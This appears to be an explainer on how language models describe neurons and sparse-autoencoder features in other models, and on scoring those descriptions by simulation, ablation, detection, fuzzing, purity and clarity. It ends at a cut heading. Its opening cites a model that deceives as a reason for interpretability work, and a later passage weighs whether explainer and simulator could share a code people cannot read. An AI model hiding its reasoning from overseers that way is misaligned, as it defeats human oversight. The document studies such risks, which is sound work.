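# Specialised explainer models and prompted general models for describing neurons and features in language models

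## What is described, and which models do the describing

Automated neuron description is a technique in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. One language model writes a short phrase, such as "legal clauses", describing the kind of text that activates a unit inside another language model. The describing model can be a general-purpose model that follows instructions or one that researchers have fine-tuned (trained further) for this task.

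Researchers want such labels because a model's outputs may not reveal how it arrived at them. OpenAI gave the example of a model that deceives. People used to label units by hand, but there are too many. GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards, has 307,200 neurons, and Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752. A human expert took six hours to label 100 of the Llama neurons for *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). At that rate, labelling all its neurons would take one person more than thirteen years of full-time work.

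### Neurons and their activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that is the model's internal state at that point in the text. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. The feed-forward step multiplies the vector by a table of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. Each output of this function is one neuron's activation at that token. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as having fired when its activation is above zero.

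A neuron has a separate activation for each token in a text. In some models the activation can fall well below zero. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct computes it as a product, SiLU(w₁·z) × (w₂·z), where z is the token's incoming vector, w₁ and w₂ are the neuron's learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth function that lets positive numbers through and brings most negative ones close to zero. When the first factor is positive and the second negative, the activation is negative. Choi and colleagues therefore describe each neuron twice, once for its highest activations and once for its lowest. The activation of one of their neurons rises at mentions of the eastern Sierra and east-coast beer, and falls at mentions of Portland, Puget Sound and other parts of the Pacific Northwest.

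### Why one neuron responds to several things

Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

The best-known explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) set out. A model has to represent far more features than it has neurons, but most features come up rarely, so they can share neurons without much confusion. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that if a layer reacts to many more features than it has neurons, the average neuron must react to more than one. The study also found what looks like superposition in real language models. Several neurons fired on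 the phrase "social security", and each also fired on many unrelated phrases. Those unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so the neurons' combined signal stood out when "social security" appeared.

A neuron can also become polysemantic without crowding. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Exactly one of four features, A to D, is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a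 geometric explanation, in which features may each have their own direction, all at right angles, and still mix within every neuron if those directions run diagonally to the neurons' axes.

Polysemanticity, whatever its cause, makes it harder to compare explainers. A polysemantic neuron may have no accurate short description, so an explainer can score badly because of the neuron it was given. OpenAI listed this among the limits of its own method.

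### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units than neurons. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the internal states of a finished model. Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried it on language models in 2023, and so, independently, did Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The SAE rewrites an internal state x as a sum:

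x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The offset b and the vectors d stay the same for every text, while the numbers f depend on the text. The SAE's encoder computes the f values from x, and its decoder multiplies each vector d by its f value and adds the results to b to rebuild x. Training pushes this sum to match x closely and also penalises large f values, so that nearly all of them are zero at any given token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs with as many as 131,000 f values, of which fewer than 60 were nonzero at once.

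Each pair of f and d is one SAE feature. The number f is the feature's activation, which varies from token to token as a neuron's does. The vector d is its decoder direction, which the feature adds to the internal state when active.

Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from a layer with 512 neurons. Some respond to DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a human evaluator who did not know which units were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. This is decent evidence that features suit short descriptions better, but it doesn't show that the model is built out of them. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic about whether features are real parts of the model or a convenient way of describing it. Training SAEs also takes a lot of compute. Choi and colleagues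 stayed with neurons partly for that reason, having found neuron descriptions useful without the extra compute.

### One neuron, three models

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce show how a neuron's description is produced and scored. One of their example neurons responds to text about reinforcement learning, the training of a system by reward.

The subject model here, meaning the one under study, is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers ran it on excerpts of up to 95 tokens from a dataset of a million chat conversations and a large sample of web text. They recorded the neuron's activation at every token and kept the excerpts with the highest peak activations. In one, a user asks for a Python function to compute an "upper confidence bound", which is used to choose among uncertain options. Another lists the settings to adjust in Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning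 algorithm. A third comes from a paper about learning to steer a vehicle.

The explainer is the model that guesses what excerpts like these have in common. It receives 10 to 20 of them, with brackets around the tokens where the neuron was most active, and writes a phrase. In this case the explainer, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, wrote "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by three sample terms.

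The simulator, the third model, then tests the description. It is given the description and a fresh excerpt, without any activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The reinforcement learning description scored 0.83. The human expert, working from the same pool of excerpts, also wrote that the neuron responds to reinforcement learning terms, but gave a longer and looser list of examples. That description scored 0.74.

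Both descriptions name the same subject, so the gap must come from the details. The conditions also differed, because the researchers' method drew 25 descriptions per neuron and kept the one that scored best, while the expert tried about three. The simulator was a Llama model fine-tuned on descriptions from a similar automated explainer, which may have given the machine's phrasing an advantage.

### From image captions to GPT-4

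Open-ended descriptions of model units began with vision models. Earlier methods could only pick a label from a fixed list, such as a set of object names. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes free text instead. Its developers took about 20,000 units from seven vision models and collected the 15 images that activated each unit most. Three people per unit then described what the active regions of those images had in common, and the developers trained a captioning model on these descriptions. To label a new unit, MILAN selects a description that is likely given the unit's images but unlikely for units in general, which filters out descriptions that would fit almost any unit.

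The early explainer was thus specialised and trained on human answers. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) instead used GPT-4 without such training. Nick Cammarata had the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons, and William Saunders came up with scoring by simulation. According to *Automated Interpretability*, course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the team ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 excerpts and showed GPT-4 the top 20 for each neuron. GPT-4 was also the simulator.

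OpenAI reported that the great majority of the resulting descriptions scored poorly. One option was to wait for better general models, since OpenAI expected explanations to improve as models did. Another was to train a model specifically to write descriptions, which Choi and colleagues did a year later.

### Reading text or reading the vector

Whether to train the explainer and what to give it as input are separate choices. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts most existing methods into two families: those that prompt an outside model with activating texts, and those that train a model to read feature vectors. But researchers can also fine-tune a model to read texts, as Choi and colleagues did, or prompt a model to read a vector without training it for the task.

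Some explainers take the vector itself as input instead of text excerpts. The prompt contains a placeholder word and a question about what it means, and researchers insert the vector into the model's internal state at that word. *SelfIE* (2024) does this without training, by taking a vector from one run of a model and inserting it into a second run of the same model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a model for the purpose and gives it the decoder directions of SAE features.

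Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, argue for describing a feature from its vector rather than from text excerpts. They say that excerpts show only what the activating texts have in common and can miss what the feature itself represents. Collecting excerpts also means running the subject model over a large body of text for every new SAE. The second point is sound, although computing a simulation score still requires true activations. The first is weaker than it looks because their explainer, which takes the vector as input, was trained on descriptions that other models had inferred from excerpts. These descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public collection.

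Training also adds more when the explainer reads a vector than when it reads text excerpts. Any language model can read excerpts, so fine-tuning improves an existing skill. A bare vector is an unfamiliar input. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that a copy of the subject model that had not been trained for this task wrote nonsense when a vector replaced a word. *SelfIE* shows that models have some ability to interpret vectors without such training.

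The table groups the main systems by what they describe and which models do the describing. One of them, *SAGE* (2025), turns a prompted model into an agent that can run its own tests. Two others aim to do more than label single features, one from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and one that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues present in *Activation Oracles* (2025).

| System | Explainer | Reads | What it does |
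|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Prompted | Examples | GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2 XL |
| Paulo and colleagues | Prompted | Examples | A 70-billion-parameter Llama model describes SAE features from 40 excerpts each |
| *SAGE* | Prompted | Examples | An agent proposes, tests and revises several descriptions per SAE feature |
| *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* | Trained | Examples | A captioning model describes units in vision models from image regions |
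| Choi and colleagues | Fine-tuned | Examples | Small models learn from the best-scoring neuron descriptions |
| *SelfIE* | Prompted | Vector | A model describes a vector from its own earlier run |
| Li and colleagues | Fine-tuned | Vector | Models learn to describe SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B |
| He and colleagues | Fine-tuned | Vector | Measured feature activations serve as the reward in training |
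| Meng and colleagues | Fine-tuned | Vector | One explainer handles features from several SAEs and models |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Fine-tuned | Vector | A model answers any question about internal states |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Fine-tuned | Vector | A model describes the whole internal state at one token |

A clean test of whether training a dedicated explainer gives better descriptions than prompting a strong general model would change only that factor. Comparing a fine-tuned model that reads vectors with a prompted model that reads excerpts also changes the input, and usually the size of the explainer.

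The answer also depends on how descriptions are judged. A simulation score measures how well a description predicts where a unit is active. Some studies instead measure whether a new description agrees with an existing one, so they cannot show that the new description is better, even when the existing one is wrong. Neither measure shows whether the unit matters to the model's behaviour because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a network may not use a feature that can be described well in words.

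## Scoring a description by simulating activations

A good description of a neuron should let someone who has only the description guess where in a new text the neuron will be active. Simulation scoring, the method of Bills and colleagues, tests this by having a language model make the guess. It works the same way whether a prompted model, a fine-tuned model or a human wrote the description, so researchers can use it to compare explainers, as long as the score doesn't favour one style of description.

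### Predicting the activation at each token

One neuron's raw activations may peak at 2 and another's at 30, so the method rescales positive activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Both the explainer's examples and the simulator's answers use this scale.

Next, the researchers choose test excerpts that the explainer has not seen. Otherwise, a description that merely repeated words from the explainer's examples would look accurate. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that GPT-4 wrote each description from five excerpts (Atkinson and Feucht give 20) and then simulated the neuron on five to ten new ones.

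The simulator's prompt starts with a short statement of the task and a hint that most activations will be 0. Several solved examples follow, each with another neuron's description and then a text, listed one token per line with the activation beside each token. The prompt ends with the description being tested and a new excerpt, and the simulator predicts the activation for each token in the excerpt.

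Predicting each token's activation with a separate prompt is slow, because every prompt repeats all the solved cases. The original method instead offers an "all at once" prompt, which puts the word "unknown" beside every token of the new excerpt. The simulator generates no text. This works because a language model computes, at each position in a text, how likely every possible next token is. Just before each "unknown", the simulator has therefore computed how likely a 0, a 1 or any other number would have been in that place, so one pass through the prompt yields predictions for the whole excerpt. Some of the solved cases also begin with a few "unknown" entries before the real numbers start, so that the simulator treats both a number and "unknown" as possible.

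Suppose that at one token the simulator puts 90% of its probability on "unknown", 5% on 0, 3% on 8 and 2% on 9. The method discards everything that isn't a number and rescales the rest to add up to 100%, which gives 50% for 0, 30% for 8 and 20% for 9. The prediction is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability (the expected value):

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2

The most likely number would have been 0, even though half of the remaining probability is on high values. The expected value takes those high values into account.

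The simulator predicts each token's activation using only the text up to and including that token. GPT-2 XL has the same restriction, so the neuron could not have responded to later words either.

The all-at-once method needs the probabilities of tokens in the prompt. Paulo and colleagues point out that the providers of leading closed models do not release these, so researchers who use such a model as the simulator have to simulate activations token by token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost $3,600 all at once and $18,700 token by token. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the token-by-token method would cost about $219,000.

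Some researchers now skip the probabilities. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which examines how much scores vary with choices of this kind, prompts Gemini Flash to write a list of numbers between 0 and 10. The study describes the predictions as token-level, but the prompt is worded to get one number per piece of text. Two papers that both report a "simulation score" may therefore not have used quite the same test.

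### From predictions to a score

The last step compares the predictions with the true activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula from OpenAI's released code, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation. All tokens from all excerpts go into one pool, and the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

where a is the true activation at a token, p is the predicted one, ā and p̄ are their averages over the pool, and Σ means adding up over every token in the pool.

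A made-up neuron responds strongly to wine and weakly to cider. The pool is one short excerpt, "the beer, wine and cider" (ignoring the comma), and the two descriptions are "wine" and "alcoholic drinks".

| | the | beer | wine | and | cider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "wine" | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "alcoholic drinks" | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

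The true activations average 2 and differ from that average by −2, −2, 6, −2 and 0. The predictions from "wine" also average 2, and differ from that average by −2, −1, 7, −2 and −2. Multiplying the two lists of differences token by token gives 4, 2, 42, 4 and 0, which add up to 52. The squared differences add up to 48 for the true activations and 62 for the predictions. The score is 52 / √(48 × 62), or about 0.95.

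The predictions from "alcoholic drinks" average 4.8, and the same steps give a score of 32 / √(48 × 76.8), or about 0.53. The broad description leads to a correct prediction of activation at wine, but a false alarm at "beer" and equally high predictions for cider and wine lower the score.

The precise description missed the cider and still scored 0.95 because the score depends on squared differences. The word "wine" alone accounts for 36 of the 48 units of squared difference in the true activations, so a description that gets the strongest activations right can miss a weak response and still score highly.

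The scale and offset of the predictions do not affect the score. If the simulator had predicted 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 from "alcoholic drinks" instead of 0, 8, 8, 0, 8, the score would still be 0.53. Chen proves that, in general, multiplying all predictions by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the correlation unchanged. A simulator is therefore not penalised for guessing too low by a constant factor or amount. The original pipeline also included a calibration step to bring predictions into line with real activations, but this step cannot change the score unless the fitted slope is zero or negative. Nonlinear changes, such as squaring every prediction, would usually change the score.

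In many excerpts the neuron never fires, and correlation is undefined for a list of zeros because the formula divides by zero. Pooling the tokens from all the excerpts avoids this problem, and the zeros then count as places where the description should predict no activation. The pooled score also depends on how well the description picks out both the right excerpts and the right tokens within them, but it doesn't measure the two separately.

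Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in true activations that the predictions account for, after the best rescaling. A score of 0.8 therefore corresponds to 64% of the variation. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, with descriptions that scored at least 0.8. In a sample of 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, Chen found an average score of 0.16.

These low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves. The OpenAI team also searched for combinations of neurons that would be easier to describe. They started from a random direction in a layer, wrote a description of it, simulated activations from that description, and adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulated activations. They repeated this cycle several times. Atkinson and Feucht report that in one layer, the directions found this way scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for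 the layer's ordinary neurons.

The score also depends on the simulator. Atkinson and Feucht note that larger models made better simulators but still fell short of humans. Paulo and colleagues got higher average simulation scores with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator than with the Llama model. So if one description scores 0.5 with one simulator and another scores 0.6 with a different simulator, the second description isn't necessarily better.

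### Random excerpts and top excerpts

The most faithful test would use random text, since that is what the subject model mostly processes, but many neurons and nearly all SAE features are inactive on most text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles and is active on about one token in 10,000. A handful of random excerpts will probably mention neither, in which case the test cannot distinguish a good description from a bad one. If the feature never fires, the correlation is undefined.

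OpenAI reported two versions of the score. The "random-only" version uses random excerpts. The "top-and-random" version adds excerpts on which the neuron is most active, five per neuron in the released data. Paulo and colleagues call this mixture standard in the literature and say that it takes little compute and reduces noise but introduces bias. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for including the top excerpts, which is that they show how well the method would work if no neuron were polysemantic.

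The bias favours broad descriptions. Leo Gao, who discovered a "don't stop" neuron during the OpenAI project, was the first on the team to notice that descriptions were too broad. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI criticised simulation scoring using a similar case, a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only "stop" is too broad, because a simulator that follows it will mark every "stop". EleutherAI argues that the simulator's predictions can still correlate highly with the real activations.

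How high an overly broad description scores depends on the excerpts. Suppose a feature has activation 10 on "stop" after "don't" and 0 everywhere else. The test pool contains 500 tokens from five top excerpts and five random ones, and each top excerpt contains one "don't stop". If "stop" does not appear in the random excerpts, the broad description "the word 'stop'" predicts the same activations as the correct one, and both score 1. If "stop" appears there once without "don't" before it, the broad description has five hits and one false alarm and scores about 0.91.

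In ordinary text the gap could be much wider. When activations are rare and all-or-nothing, the correlation is close to √(precision × recall), where recall is the share of active tokens that the description covers and precision is the share of covered tokens that are active. The broad description has perfect recall, but if only one "stop" in ten follows "don't", its precision is 0.1 and it would score about 0.32 over a large random sample.

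This is also why the mixture needs random text. The neuron fires in the top excerpts, so they mostly test recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a "pet" neuron and six pictures, three of pets and three of wild animals. The descriptions "animal" and "pet" both have a recall of 1, and only the wild animals reveal that "animal" has a precision of one half. Random excerpts serve the same purpose as the wild animals, but five of them will seldom include text that fits a broad description without activating the neuron.

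The same study tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions. It randomly deleted half of the correct labels to mimic a description that is too narrow, and separately added false labels to mimic one that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Plain correlation passed both tests, while correlation on top-and-random samples did not. These results suggest that most of the bias EleutherAI attributes to simulation scoring in general comes from the choice of excerpts. The formula penalises false alarms when the sample contains enough of them.

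Top excerpts also leave out most of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng switched off the neurons of an image classifier one at a time and measured how much the classifier's predictions changed on each picture. On average, the 100 pictures out of 50,000 that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dogs at lower ones, so a description based on the top pictures missed the dogs. The figures for language models may well differ.

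A larger random sample would fix both problems but take more compute. *Beyond Top Activations* proposes importance sampling as a compromise for tests in which people label pictures. It uses a model to guess which pictures are likely to be informative, samples those more often, and then weights each picture to correct for how often it was picked. The same method could work for text, where it would provide enough active tokens without overstating how common they are.

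The choice of excerpts can determine which explainer scores higher. Using top-and-random excerpts inflates the score of an explainer that tends to write broad phrases, while using only a few random excerpts may let chance hide a real difference. A result that holds on both kinds of excerpts is stronger evidence than a large gap on either one alone.

### Replacing the neuron with its simulation

A correlation measures how well the predictions match the activations but not whether the mismatches matter to the subject model. Bills and colleagues also developed ablation scoring, which tests this directly. The researchers run the subject model on the same text three times. The first run is normal. In the second they overwrite the neuron's activation at every token with the simulated value, and in the third they overwrite it with the neuron's average activation. Then they compare the model's predictions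 for the next token:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities in the normal run and in the run with simulated activations, averaged over all tokens and texts. D(average) is the same distance for the run with average activations. Both use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. If D(simulated) is 0.002 and D(average) is 0.008, the score is 0.75. A perfect simulation scores 1, one that is only as good as the constant average scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

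The ablation score, unlike the correlation, depends on the scale of the predictions. Before using a prediction of 7 out of 10 in the subject model, researchers must convert it into the neuron's own units by multiplying it by one constant and adding another. The OpenAI team calculated the two constants from the correlation between predicted and true activations. Oikarinen and Weng instead searched for the constants that gave the best ablation score on separate data, which led to noticeably higher scores but took more computation.

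Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute because each description needs extra runs of the subject model. The OpenAI team treated it as the gold standard but used correlation for most of their results, after finding that correlation was a reasonable proxy. Oikarinen and Weng later found the same in image classifiers, using a measure based on the classifier's loss. Descriptions with higher correlations also had higher ablation scores, and the relationship was roughly quadratic.

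If errors matter about equally at every token, the ablation score should be close to r², the square of the correlation between predicted and real activations. This is because predictions with correlation r, after the best rescaling, leave a share 1 − r² of the variation in activations unexplained, and for small changes the Jensen–Shannon divergence grows with the square of the error. A correlation of 0.5 would mean that the simulation reproduces only a quarter of the neuron's effect, and a correlation of 0.16 would mean about 3%. This fits the results. Oikarinen and Weng report that most of the 2023 descriptions had ablation scores very close to 0 on random excerpts. In their own tests on an image classifier, earlier methods averaged about 0.02 or less, and their new method averaged 0.07.

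If the ablation score is roughly the square of the correlation, the two will usually rank descriptions the same way because of the arithmetic, so the ablation score adds little independent support. It adds most when a neuron has a large effect at a few tokens that barely influence the correlation.

Even a perfect ablation score would not show what a neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The description "full stops" would predict its activations equally well in both cases. OpenAI also warns that a high-scoring description could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only records a correlation.

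### When explainer and simulator make the same mistake

Oikarinen and Weng argue that the explainer and simulator should be different models, rather than both being GPT-4, because a description can score well when both models misinterpret it in the same way. Suppose a neuron responds to text about civil lawsuits, but the explainer describes it as responding to "criminal trials". If the simulator also treats civil lawsuits as criminal trials, it will predict high activations for text about civil lawsuits, and the wrong description will score well even though it would mislead people. In an extreme case, the description could be in a code that the two models share but people cannot read.

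The OpenAI team knew of the second possibility and checked whether people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions. According to Atkinson and Feucht, people did. Paulo and colleagues later had people rate 81 descriptions of SAE features on a four-point scale for how well each fitted texts on which the feature was active. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the simulation scores. This rules out the idea that high scores mostly come from unreadable codes, but there could still be many individual errors. A person who sees a plausible phrase beside a few matching excerpts may also miss that the phrase is too broad.

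Another check is to simulate the activations with a different model. Chen gave GPT-4's descriptions of 400 neurons to Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.197 with the true activations, slightly above the 0.160 for GPT-4's own predictions. When Chen shuffled the descriptions among the neurons, Jev's average fell to 0.017. The descriptions therefore contain information that a model from another developer can use. Jev's training data are secret and may include OpenAI's published descriptions, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern on 49 SAE features, with averages of 0.194 for the real descriptions and 0.019 for shuffled ones.

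These results make it unlikely that GPT-4 writes descriptions in a private code that only GPT-4 can interpret. A misunderstanding shared by the explainer and simulator is harder to rule out, since models from different developers learn from much the same text and may have picked up the same mistakes. Oikarinen and Weng's work on images raised a related concern, because their best explainer and their simulator were different models from the same family, which may have given the explainer an advantage. When they repeated the comparison with a simulator from another family, that explainer still did best.

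Specialised explainers are at greater risk than prompted models of scoring well because their wording suits a particular simulator. A prompted model writes its description without feedback from the simulator. A researcher who trains an explainer on high-scoring descriptions, or samples many descriptions and keeps the best, selects for whatever raises the score, including such wording. A specialised explainer's lead is therefore more convincing if it holds with a simulator that wasn't used to train the explainer or choose its descriptions.

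## Scoring a description by other tests

In simulation, a model has to predict an activation for every token. Most of the alternatives require only a yes or no about a piece of text, and they take less compute. Some of them also distinguish descriptions that fit too many texts from those that fit too few, which a correlation does not.

### Too broad and too narrow

EleutherAI treats a description as a classifier that sorts whole texts into those that should activate the feature and those that shouldn't. It therefore measures the description's precision and recall over texts instead of tokens.

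A test of the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" might use ten excerpts. The feature is active on four of them, two containing "don't stop" and two containing "won't stop". Two more contain "stop" in phrases such as "bus stop", and the last four don't contain the word. The description "the word 'stop'" fits six excerpts, including all four active ones, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 4/6, or 0.67. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" fits only two excerpts, both active, so its recall is 0.5 and its precision is 1.

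### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the scoring model receives the description and five excerpts in random order. It returns a 1 for each excerpt that it predicts will activate the feature and a 0 for each of the others. In one solved example from the prompt that Paulo and colleagues use, the description is about American football positions. Excerpts mentioning a tight end or a tackle get a 1, and an excerpt about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* gets a 0.

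Each description was tested on 100 excerpts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. Descriptions written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a median score of 0.74, compared with 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random. Scoring 100,000 features this way with the same Llama model would cost about $590, a sixth of the price of the cheaper form of simulation.

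When active and inactive excerpts count equally, the broad description of the "stop" feature scores 0.83, because it gets every active excerpt right and four of the six inactive ones. The narrow description scores 0.75. But if random text replaces the two "bus stop" excerpts, the broad description scores 1 and the narrow one stays at 0.75. Detection therefore has the same weakness as simulation on top-and-random excerpts. EleutherAI acknowledges that its tests favour recall for this reason, and has experimented with taking inactive excerpts from features with similar decoder directions.

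Fuzzing tests a description on individual tokens. The scoring model is given excerpts with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. EleutherAI's version uses 70 excerpts per feature, and the feature is active in all of them. In 50 excerpts, the marked tokens are the ones where the feature fired, and in the other 20 they are randomly chosen from the remaining tokens. The description "the word 'stop'" would score very well, since a randomly chosen wrong token will almost never be another "stop".

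The two tests can give very different scores. Paulo and colleagues describe one feature as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. This description scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could match a marked "is" to it, but 0.43 on detection, because it gives little idea of which texts activate the feature. Another description, of web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the model had to work out which part of the address activates the feature.

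Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings, at 0.69 compared with 0.59 for detection, but human raters can miss descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI found that its scorer mostly failed to recognise wrong marks, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found fuzzing unreliable under every set-up change tested.

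### Purity

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called purity, which is based on activation strength. The scoring model uses the description to rate natural excerpts, some with strong activations and others with weaker ones. It gives each excerpt 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. The researchers discard the excerpts rated 1 and sort the rest by activation, strongest first. For each excerpt rated 2, they calculate the share of excerpts up to and including that one that are rated 2. Purity is the average of these shares, known as average precision.

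Suppose the four active "stop" excerpts, from strongest to weakest, contain "don't", "won't", "don't" and "won't". With the narrow description, only the first and third get a 2. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so purity is 0.83. With the broad description, all four get a 2, and so do the two "bus stop" excerpts. Those two tie with the other inactive excerpts at zero, so the shares are 1 four times and 6/10 twice, and purity is 0.87. The correct description has a purity of 1.

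The word "precision" can mislead here, because average precision treats the feature as the classifier and the description as the truth, which is the reverse of EleutherAI's view. When purity is low because the feature activates strongly on texts that don't fit the description, the description has poor recall in the sense used above. Purity is therefore useful for polysemantic neurons, whose descriptions often name one meaning and omit the others.

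Puri and colleagues applied the test to the neuron descriptions from Choi and colleagues and found that many had high simulation scores but low purity. Purity was lower among the 10% of descriptions with the highest simulation scores than in the whole sample. They attribute this to the fine-tuning, because the explainer was trained on descriptions chosen for their simulation scores. This explanation is plausible but not established, since selecting a prompted model's descriptions by simulation score might have the same effect.

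### Writing new text from the description

In a generation test, a model is given only the description and writes texts that should activate the feature, and the researchers then run the subject model on those texts. EleutherAI asked for ten texts per description and counted how many activated the feature. A significant fraction of descriptions produced no activating text.

Puri and colleagues call their version clarity. If P is the chance that a written text activates the feature more strongly than a random natural text does, clarity is |2P − 1|. A P of 0.9 gives a clarity of 0.8, and a P of 0.5, which means no difference, gives 0. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that encodes a concept through negative activations can also score well.

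One of their features fires on the expression "under someone's belt", and its description was just "belt". Purity was high because the excerpts that strongly activated the feature contained the word "belt" and few others did. Clarity was low because a model told to write about belts will seldom use that expression. Errors like this are common enough with SAE features to change how they compare with neurons. On the small model Gemma-2-2b, neurons averaged 0.67 for clarity and SAE features 0.57, but for purity neurons averaged 0.61 and SAE features 0.69.

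A description that is too broad or too narrow can also pass a generation test. If a feature activates only on "don't stop" but is described as "the word 'stop'", a model given that description might happen to write only sentences with "don't stop", which would all activate the feature. A narrow description passes easily because nobody asks the model for texts that the description leaves out.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured both precision and recall for 300 of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each into a sentence. For recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fitted the description. They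 checked the resulting sentences by hand.

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56 and had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score.

To explain the mismatch, they give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random excerpts in the simulation test have about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. In their own test, half of the sentences written for this description should contain "2001".

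These figures are disappointing for the best-scoring fraction of one percent of neurons, but two choices make them look worse. Any activation above zero counted as firing, however weak, whereas GPT-4 had written its descriptions from the strongest activations. Every description in the sample also scored between 0.8 and 1, which is too narrow a range to show much correlation, so the result doesn't show that simulation scores are uninformative across their whole range.

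### Agreement with a reference description

The test that uses the least compute compares a new description with a reference description, without running the subject model. Either a judge model rates how close the two are in meaning, or an embedding model turns both into vectors and the score is the similarity between the vectors.

If the reference reads "the word 'stop'", an explainer that correctly adds "after 'don't' or 'won't'" may score lower as a result. Li and colleagues found that their trained explainers outscored even the reference descriptions, which they attributed to noise in the references. Similarly worded descriptions can also differ in quality. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, descriptions of the same feature stayed close in meaning while their scores on other tests varied widely, though in some experiments the test excerpts also changed.

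Scoring descriptions by their agreement with reference descriptions favours a specialised explainer trained on references of the same kind. Its training teaches it the references' vocabulary and level of detail, which a prompted model has not been trained to match.

### When a feature fires and what it does

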